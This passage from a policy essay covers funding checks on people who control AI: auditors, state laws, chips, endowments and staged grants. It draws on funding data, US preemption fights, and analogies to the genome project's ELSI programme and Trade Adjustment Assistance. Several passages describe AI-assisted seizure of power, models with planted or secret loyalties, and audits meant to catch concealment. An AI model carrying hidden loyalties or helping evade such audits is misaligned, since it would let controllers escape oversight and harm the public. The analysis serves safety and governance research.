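A donor could make an earmark firmer by setting a minimum share for specific kinds of checks, on top of what they gave before, and having an outsider classify the grants afterwards. But evaluators may then have to choose between a weak auditor and an excellent research project. Letting unspent money roll over to the next year would help, because they wouldn't have to fund the weak auditor just to meet the minimum.

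The 2026 round could show whether 2025 was unusual. The Survival and Flourishing Fund again planned $2 million to $4 million for each special track, out of $20 million to $40 million overall. It expected to announce the main results in September, but searches did not find them.

### Other money for research and checks

Tallinn's round pairs the two kinds of work fairly well if one ignores the labels. For every dollar that went to obedience research, about 59 cents went to direct checks and $2.16 to policy. But other funders spend much more on research. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, offered about $40 million through one call for technical AI safety research, more than six times what Tallinn's round gave to obedience research. It has also made large governance grants, including $55 million in 2019 to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at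 Georgetown University.

The OpenAI Foundation could outspend them all. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the foundation received a stake of about 26% in the company, then worth about $130 billion, and announced a $25 billion commitment to health and what it calls AI resilience. Some of that could pay for checks. In October 2026, through one of its main programmes, the foundation announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits that provide community services, arts and local journalism (*Supporting Communities*, 2026). That is more than Tallinn's 2025 round, but apart from some of the journalism, very little of it would restrain anyone who controls AI.

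A smaller fund, the Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), comes closer to the purpose. It offers about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and mentions independent evaluators and neutral parties who could verify agreements. Such countries might be harder for an American president or chief executive to capture, but they would have less access to the AI systems.

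The largest new source of funding may be the staff of AI companies. Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and its employees have pledged shares worth billions of dollars. Anthropic has also proposed a Public Benefit Fund that would exclude political giving. This would stop the company from using the fund to buy political influence. But several of the most useful checks need new laws, and the fund could do little to help candidates who would vote for them.

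Other people in the industry have no such limit. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light regulation of AI. That is about 34 times what direct checks received in Tallinn's round. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, more than five times what those checks received, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

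A gift like Anthropic's may help pass laws that restrain AI companies, including Anthropic, but it also makes the campaign for those laws partly dependent on a company they would govern. A safety rule that Anthropic already follows would cost its rivals more than it costs Anthropic, and the rule's opponents can say so whether or not that was the motive for the gift. The more serious worry is that a campaign that needs another $20 million next year may hesitate to propose some rules at all, such as one that has outsiders examine who commands Claude.

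### When the money comes from AI

Medicine has a problem similar to the one the Gujarat trial found when factories paid their own auditors. A 2017 Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that studies of drugs and devices were about a third more likely to reach favourable conclusions if the manufacturer had sponsored them. A sponsor can get this result without falsifying anything, by choosing which studies to pay for and which comparisons they make.

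AVERI refuses money from frontier AI companies and their executives, but that rule doesn't cover a donor who only owns shares. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, calls Jaan Tallinn one of Anthropic's largest shareholders. Shapira is a recommender in the 2026 round and presents this as a way to put Anthropic's money to good use. Estonian World's *Estonian tech pioneer Jaan Tallinn named to the TIME100 Philanthropy list* (2026) says Tallinn holds an unusual position between the AI companies and the groups that scrutinise them, and that he has helped direct about $150 million to more than 300 projects through the fund.

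One of those projects is METR, for which the 2025 round recommended $548,000. METR now assesses Anthropic from the inside. Under Anthropic's rule, evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but they can still depend on a donor who does. If METR published a finding that halved Anthropic's value, one of METR's supporters would lose a great deal of money.

There is no sign that Tallinn has used his grants to protect his investment. According to Shapira, he wants to fund speed limits on training, liability laws and global off switches, all of which could cost Anthropic's shareholders a lot of money. He also leaves most of the choices to recommenders and publishes the results. But the arrangement relies on his character, and the next donor who holds shares may care more about their price. Dustin Moskovitz, the main donor behind Coefficient Giving, was also an early investor in Anthropic.

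Evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Two of the Main Track's six recommenders, Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, lead MIRI. Only $46,000 of MIRI's $1.6 million came from the Main Track, so other people decided on most of the money. But the field is small, and many people qualified to judge grants work for organisations that need them.

A levy on AI companies is the strongest way to protect a check's independence, because the companies can't withdraw the money when they dislike a report. The board that oversees American auditors, mentioned earlier as a model for AI, charges listed companies a fee based on their market value. A 0.01% levy on an AI company's annual revenue of $50 billion would raise $5 million a year, more than Tallinn's round gave to direct checks. But legislators can abolish a levy. In 2025, the House of Representatives voted to close the audit board and move its work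 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, though the measure didn't survive in the Senate.

Without a law, companies could pay into a blind pool, in which a third party keeps recipients from knowing who gave the money. But with only six or so large AI companies, recipients could easily guess the donors. A commitment to fund the work for several years, which the companies cannot take back, would matter more.

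A body with an endowment doesn't rely on donors to keep giving. At a withdrawal rate of 4% a year, it would need about $163 million to cover the $6.5 million annual budget that AVERI planned. That is nearly five times Tallinn's 2025 round but a small part of what AI company staff have pledged. The body would have to sell any AI shares it received, or its income would depend on the companies it watches. An endowed auditor can also become lazy, since nobody can cut its budget for doing poor work.

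Small donors rarely have a stake in what an auditor finds, and losing any one of them matters little. One pooled fund for reducing catastrophic risks has more than 2,000 individual donors and considers whether their support would help a grantee show that it is independent of large funders and industry. Raising money this way takes time, and small donors may prefer causes that are easier to explain than an audit of training logs.

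Tallinn's fund tries to attract more donors through matching pledges, which made up about $9.7 million of the 2025 round. METR's $548,000, for instance, included $428,000 that it could receive only if it raised the same amount elsewhere by the end of September 2026. Matching reduces dependence on Tallinn, though the new donors may be other people who got rich from AI.

Lightcone Commons, a newer way to pool money, is less suited to funding checks on powerful people. Donors share the cost of projects they all like, see the evaluations first, commit nothing in advance, and can leave at any time. Those terms should attract busy people with new fortunes. But an auditor most needs its money just after it has upset somebody powerful, and donors are free to leave then. Evaluators earn 2% of the money that donors entrust to them, so they have a reason not to recommend grants that would annoy those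 donors.

### The genome project's fixed share

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read human DNA, funded scrutiny of its own work. In 1988, James Watson, who led the American effort at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), announced that part of the budget would go to studying the project's ethical, legal and social implications. The resulting programme, known as ELSI, began with about 3% of the NIH's genome budget, and in 1993 Congress required it to receive at least 5%.

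This earmark lasted. Congress had set the share by law, a separate office awarded the grants, and the amount grew with the science budget. In the earlier model, moving 5% of the research budget to a check is worthwhile if the check blocks at least about 1.5% of seizures. A 5% share of Coefficient Giving's $40 million call would have provided $2 million for checks, over half of what Tallinn's round gave them.

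ELSI created a field of research that had hardly existed. Its grants paid for studies of how patients respond to genetic tests, how insurers might use the results, and who should be allowed to see them. In 1995, its working group helped write recommendations against genetic discrimination in health insurance, which contributed to a debate that ended in 2008 with the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act. The Act covers health insurance and employment but not life insurance.

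The main criticism was that the programme had little influence on policy. A House committee complained in 1992 that the programme's research had no clear way of reaching government decision-makers. The working group could advise the people who ran the genome project but could not overrule them, and they controlled its budget. Its chair, the lawyer Lori Andrews, resigned in 1996 over its lack of independence, and the NIH dissolved the group the following year. The 2008 act came five years after the project finished.

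A fixed share for checks on AI could fail in the same way. Scholars could write excellent papers about power concentration for years while nobody gained the authority to inspect a training run. To reduce this risk, a donor could reserve most of the share for groups that bring cases, carry out audits or draft laws, and have someone other than the research programme's managers control the share. The donor still couldn't give those groups legal powers.

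### Whether money is the bottleneck

Whether checks need more money depends partly on how much they could use well. In *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*, Mowshowitz (2025) recalls that as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2021, he struggled to find applications worth funding. By 2025, when he served on its Freedom Track, there were many good ones, and some applicants were outgrowing what the fund could provide. The fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists more grants that recommenders wanted to make but Tallinn's money didn't cover.

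Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, says the 2026 round had even better opportunities, and that he would happily have given his choices vastly more money than the round had available. He also says the process was breaking down. Recommenders had a suggested 30 hours to consider over 200 applications, or about nine minutes each. He spent longer than that and still felt short of time. He expects a lot of new money from people who can sell shares when Anthropic and OpenAI go public, and fears that much of it will go to safe, familiar choices or to people who are good at extracting money from donors.

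His evidence covers the whole field, most of which doesn't work on checks. He also helps choose the grants and is an evaluator for the new platform. But the 2025 figures fit his account. The grant recommended for LASST was $150,000, which would barely pay for one experienced lawyer and some expenses for a year. Money is probably still the main limit for groups of that size.

Auditing bodies would run out of suitable people sooner. Finding a planted loyalty takes much the same skills as the work of researchers whom AI companies pay very highly. Suppose auditing bodies could recruit 20 such people a year at $300,000 each. They could make good use of an extra $6 million, but an extra $60 million would mostly raise salaries or pay people who would miss what they were looking for. Some of that money would do more good training auditors. Most of them will learn the necessary skills in alignment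 research, which is another reason to keep funding it.

Political will is hardest to find where a check has to override the people in charge. A grant can't make Anthropic or OpenAI open its training records to an auditor it dislikes, or make a regulator challenge the president who appointed its leaders. Money can pay for campaigns and the drafting of laws, but American law bars charities from supporting candidates and limits their lobbying, so a foundation's grant can't fund everything that a political group's $125 million can. Donors who can give to politics as individuals may so do more for checks by supporting a few determined legislators than by adding to a foundation's budget for governance research.

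## Whether the checks arrive in time and last

A well-designed, well-funded check can still come too late or disappear before anyone needs it, so a funder who pays for obedience research and checks may end up with only the research. This is the best argument for discounting. Once researchers publish a way to make AI more obedient, nobody can withdraw it. But an auditing body takes years to build, and its opponents can then cut its budget, put their friends in charge or repeal the law behind it.

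But the benefits of published research are as permanent as the harm. In the earlier model, research that raises the risk of a human seizure of power from 5% to 8% is worth funding even if no check ever works. Permanence is dangerous when the research would do net harm without a check. If the research instead raises that risk to 12%, it lowers the expected loss by 0.019 when a check blocks half of seizures, but raises the loss by 0.012 when the check fails. The funder should pay for this research only if the check has at least a 39% chance of working when somebody attempts a seizure.

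### When the checks begin

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*. After that, a company might be able to train new models with few human witnesses. In July 2026, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. The table compares the checks with both dates.

| Check | Start | Compared with March 2028 | Compared with October 2032 |
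|---|---|---|---|
| California's whistleblower rules | January 2026 | 26 months before | 6 years 9 months before |
| European Commission's enforcement powers | August 2026 | 19 months before | 6 years 2 months before |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | 14 months before | 5 years 9 months before |
| Audits that can catch most concealment (AAL-3) | Early 2027 at best | About a year before | More than 5 years before |
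| Compulsory yearly audits in Illinois | January 2028 | 2 months before | 4 years 9 months before |
| Tamper-resistant chips in general use at the frontier | Late 2030 to late 2034 | 2.5 to 6.7 years after | Between 2 years before and 2 years after |

The chip dates assume that a manufacturer starts work in January 2027, and the AAL-3 date assumes prompt investment in auditing.

Some people in the industry expect very fast progress. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that if the current trend holds, AI could in 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. The Decoder reported in May that Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of an AI building its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. These forecasts come from a company that sells AI, and OpenAI's date is a target. But if they are right, only the laws already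 in force and the voluntary agreements with evaluators have much time to work. A donor who believes the forecasts should pay for lawyers for whistleblowers and engineers for regulators, and leave work on chips to other funders.

The slow view comes from a panel of experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would arrive before 2100 and, if it did, expected it in 2050. Forecasters with strong track records said 2047. To count as AGI, AI had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute thinks the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A plotter also doesn't need AI that meets this definition, since a system could be brilliant at hacking and military planning but poor at many other jobs. There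 may therefore be much less time to put the checks in place than these dates imply.

If progress is that slow, all the checks in the table will start in time, but they will have to last for decades. Suppose a check blocks half of seizures and has a 5% chance of being abolished each year. The chance that it still exists and blocks a seizure is 45% after two years and 18% after 20 years, and 18% is slightly less than it needs to justify half of the research budget. A funder who expects slow progress should therefore worry more about checks being abolished than about when they start.

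### While controllers still need people

A more pessimistic argument is that checks work only while controllers depend on other people. This follows naturally from Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar's account of how AI makes coups easier, though they do not draw the conclusion themselves. A judge can stop a training run because engineers obey the order, guards let the inspectors in, and customers would leave a company that defied the court. A controller who has replaced the engineers and guards with loyal AI can ignore the judge. If he also has a decisive lead, meaning his AI is so far ahead of everyone else's that nobody could stop him, he can ignore the customers and the government too.

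One reply is that checks introduced early can preserve this dependence. The minimum number of human reviewers suggested earlier would preserve it inside a company, and a legislature could require soldiers to stay in command of weapons used at home. Shared access to the best models would make a decisive lead less likely. A controller is more likely to accept such rules while he still needs staff, chips and customers.

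A rule that makes a company wait for ten reviewers will make it slower than a rival without one, and its leaders will be tempted to drop the rule as soon as competition becomes intense. Law-following AI and tamper-resistant chips could keep working after most of the people had gone, but they need more research and would come later. Whistleblower laws and audits may be most useful for restraining the people who control AI until those technical checks are ready.

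Overseers can also use AI. An auditor's system could read every training record at a company, which no human team could do. But the auditor may have to use an older system than the company does. Anthropic reported in June that the length of task AI can complete was doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a system six months behind could handle tasks about a third as long, and one a year behind only an eighth as long.

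A plotter has to hide every falsified record, which gives the auditor one advantage, because finding a single one may be enough to expose the plot. But the auditor should use a rival company's model, because one supplied by the company under examination could be secretly loyal to the plotter.

The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 tests some of these worries. Anthropic said its models could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It kept the model from the public and gave it to partners through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic chose the partners and set the terms. Within days, the chair of the Federal Reserve and the Treasury secretary met the heads of large American banks to discuss the danger.

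An ability that would be useful in a coup had therefore arrived while one company controlled access to it. Audits good enough to catch a deceptive executive did not yet exist, and compulsory audits in Illinois were nearly two years away. But there is no sign that Anthropic abused its position, and releasing the model to everyone would have helped criminals. Several organisations had access, and Anthropic still depended on its staff and customers. By September, OpenAI was also restricting the most powerful cyber tools in its own model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Axios. The episode is good evidence that dangerous abilities can arrive before the checks, but it does not show that one company had a decisive lead.

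### Washington and the state laws

Most American checks on AI developers are state laws, and the federal government has repeatedly tried to override them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025, he ordered the Justice Department to create a task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge them, and cut off some federal broadband money to states with laws his administration considered onerous. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which some state laws would give way to federal rules. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none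 of these measures is a statute. The task force has since become part of a larger Justice Department body that coordinates criminal and civil enforcement involving AI, according to MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force*.

States have kept passing laws anyway, as ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported six months after the order. But federal pressure can keep a check from becoming law. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed a bill that would have made large developers publish safety plans and given whistleblowers the right to sue. It passed a House committee without opposition. The White House then wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", and it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later defeated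 a sitting state senator in a primary, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

Colorado still has a law, but it lost much of its force. In April 2026, the Justice Department joined a lawsuit against the original law, and the parties agreed to a court order that temporarily stopped the state's attorney general from enforcing either that law or its replacement, as Legal 500's *Automated Decisions* (2026) explains. Colorado passed the narrower replacement before any judge had decided whether the original was valid. A law on decisions such as hiring matters little to a usurper, but the same tactics could work against an audit law.

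The most serious threat has come from Congress. Trahan and Obernolte's draft, also covered in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), includes a three-year block on state laws. If the block began in early 2027, it would last until 2030, well past OpenAI's target date. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December debate, according to Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

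In July, the draft's sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. All three are central to the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Trahan's rewrite would spare stricter state laws, but courts would have to decide which laws are stricter.

The November elections improved the prospects for state laws. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to Lau and colleagues. They can block a bill that overrides strong state laws, but they would need up to 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to pass a stronger federal law over Trump's veto. A stalemate would leave the state laws in place. The states also have some bipartisan support. In September, 26 attorneys general asked Congress to protect the states' authority, according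 to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026).

Courts may also help state laws last. At a November hearing, appeals judges appeared sceptical of xAI's attempt to block California's law on disclosing training data, according to Atkins (2026), *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*. By early December 2026, Congress had not overridden any state's AI law. It has proved easier to weaken, delay or not enforce state laws than to remove them.

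### Anthropic's pause pledge

A company's promise is easier to remove than a law. In February 2026, less than two and a half years after publishing its first safety policy, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over a competitor.

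A reasonable argument for the change is that a pause by one company may let a less careful rival move ahead. But the pledge would have been most valuable in that kind of race. Anthropic wrote the pledge, judged its own compliance, and could change the terms without anyone else's consent.

Anthropic still paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer of 2026, after dropping the pledge, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. But outsiders could no longer point to a broken promise if the company decided to keep training. The agreements with embedded evaluators have the same weakness. A donor should give little credit to a voluntary check unless somebody outside the company can enforce it.

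### Compensation for freer trade

Pairing obedience research with checks on the people who control AI resembles a bargain that American politicians made over trade. Economists expected lower tariffs to benefit the country as a whole but eliminate some workers' jobs. In 1962, Congress therefore created Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered those workers training and income support. The program was supposed to make lower tariffs acceptable despite the harm they caused, as the checks are supposed to do for obedience research.

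Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, reports that the US trade adjustment programme helped nobody for more than six years, with officials approving none of the first 26 applications. Congress had tightened the eligibility rules during negotiations, and the commission that ran the programme interpreted them even more strictly. A looser law in 1974 led to 1.3 million approvals by 1981. The Reagan administration then took a harder line, and the approval rate fell from 81% in 1980 to below 15% in the next two years.

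The programme also reached few of the people hurt by Chinese imports in the early 2000s. Leibenluft cites an estimate that as many as 2 million jobs disappeared. Between 2004 and 2006, the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. Some of those covered had lost their jobs for other reasons, so it may have reached even fewer of the people hurt by imports than these figures suggest.

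In *How responsive is Trade Adjustment Assistance?*, Kim and Pelc (2021) partly defend the programme. Using 20 years of petitions, they found that it responded 1.7 to 3.3 times more strongly to job losses from trade than other estimates suggested. But its response had weakened considerably since the 1990s, while opposition to free trade was growing.

Workers who did get help may have benefited. A 2012 evaluation put the programme's net cost to society at about $54,000 per participant, but it followed workers for only four years, during a deep recession. The economist Benjamin Hyman later compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones, and found that retraining raised earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. The programme's worst failure was probably that it reached too few workers, and the politicians who had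 promised the programme did little to change that.

Congress extended Trade Adjustment Assistance in 2015, alongside a bill that gave the president authority to negotiate trade deals. The law that extended the programme also set dates for cutting its benefits and then closing it to new workers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2023). The cuts came in July 2021, and new approvals stopped a year later. The House twice passed bills that would have extended the programme again, but the extension never became law.

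The U.S. Department of Labor said in 2022 that the closure of Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) would affect nearly 100,000 workers a year. By March 2025, 1,147 petitions covering an estimated 192,296 workers were waiting for investigations that the law no longer allowed, according to the department's *TAA Termination Impacts* (2025).

The 2015 law did not cancel existing trade agreements when the compensation ran out. The comparison with AI is imperfect, but the difference makes the lesson more worrying for a funder, because a government can raise tariffs again and nobody can unpublish a research result. The programme's supporters won improvements when they had something to withhold. In 2002, for example, Democrats insisted on expanding it in return for their votes on trade negotiations. A funder who pays for all of the research at the start gives up any similar leverage.

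### How a funder could commit itself

A funder can reduce these risks by deciding in advance when to pay and what to do if a check fails. The simplest method is to pay for the check first. Suppose a funder has $10 million a year, and a check costs $1 million a year for five years. Paying for the check annually leaves $9 million a year for alignment research. Paying all $5 million at the start leaves $5 million for research in the first year and $10 million in each of the next four. Total research funding is the same, but $4 million of the research is delayed by one to four years.

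A stricter version would hold back all research money until the check works. Waiting for compulsory audits in Illinois would delay the research by at least 13 months from December 2026. Waiting for tamper-resistant chips could take four to eight years. That would be reckless for anyone who expects fast AI progress.

Releasing the money in stages is a compromise. In the earlier model, suppose a check has an even chance of getting started, blocks half of seizures if it does, and does nothing otherwise. The expected losses are:

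| When the funder releases the research money | Loss if research raises seizure risk to 8% | Loss if research raises seizure risk to 12% |
|---|---|---|
| All at the start | 0.201 | 0.227 |
| Half at the start, half once the check works | 0.206 | 0.223 |
| Nothing until the check works | 0.212 | 0.221 |

Even without counting the cost of delay, waiting is a mistake in the 8% case, because the research does good with or without the check. In the 12% case, holding everything back is better than paying at the start, even allowing for delay, unless the chance that the research comes too late is above about 63%. A funder should therefore stage the grants most likely to help a usurper and pay for the rest immediately. Research on detecting hidden aims should never wait for an auditor, because the auditor needs it.

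Funders should base the conditions for releasing money on what a check has done. Trade Adjustment Assistance existed in law for years before it helped a single worker, so the passage of an audit law would be a poor condition. A better one would be that an auditor has read a leading company's training records and published a report the company couldn't edit. A research team that runs out of money for six months under staged funding may lose its best people to AI companies, a drawback the table omits. If companies replace most of the money a funder withholds, the threat to withhold it gives the funder little leverage over them.

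Long-term funding protects a check from donors who lose interest. An endowment for a body with AVERI's planned budget of $6.5 million a year would cost about $163 million, as calculated earlier, while five years of funding would cost $32.5 million. The roughly $130 million difference could pay for alignment research now. On the fast view, five years of funding is the better choice, because most of an endowment's income would come after the danger had arrived. On the slow view, five years is too short. A funder who is unsure could start with five years and commit to deciding on renewal two years before the money runs out, so the auditor has time to find other donors.

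A funder can also announce that it will return to discounting if the check fails. In the first version of the model, returning to discounting would raise the discount on the research from 26% to 54%. The promise doesn't reduce alignment work while the check operates. If the check fails, projects that are no better than the alternatives after the larger discount would lose their funding, but nobody could withdraw the work they had already published.

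The funder should define failure in advance, for example as an auditor losing access to training records for six months. Anthropic's pledge shows why someone else should judge whether the check has failed. An outside trustee could hold the remaining money and redirect it if that happens, which would also give alignment researchers a reason to defend the check. Trade Adjustment Assistance lacked such allies, since supporters of freer trade lost little when it ended.

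### A promised check as an excuse

Promising a check may make people less careful. American unions called Trade Adjustment Assistance "burial insurance" because they saw it as a poor substitute for protecting jobs. Leibenluft observes that politicians used the program as an excuse to avoid trade policies that might have prevented some of the losses. For example, after China joined the World Trade Organization, the United States did not activate special safeguards against import surges.

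A funder could make the same mistake by approving a dangerous project because an auditor is supposed to be ready in two years. If the project raises the seizure risk to 12%, it reduces the expected loss only if the check has more than a 39% chance of working. A funder who believes the chance is 50% would approve the project, but if the true chance is 25%, the project increases the expected loss by about 0.004.

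The safest rule is to count a check in funding decisions only after it has worked at least once. This would delay some projects that would have turned out well, reducing protection against AI takeover. But it would not delay research that is worth funding without any check, which in the model includes all research that keeps the seizure risk below about 10.6%.
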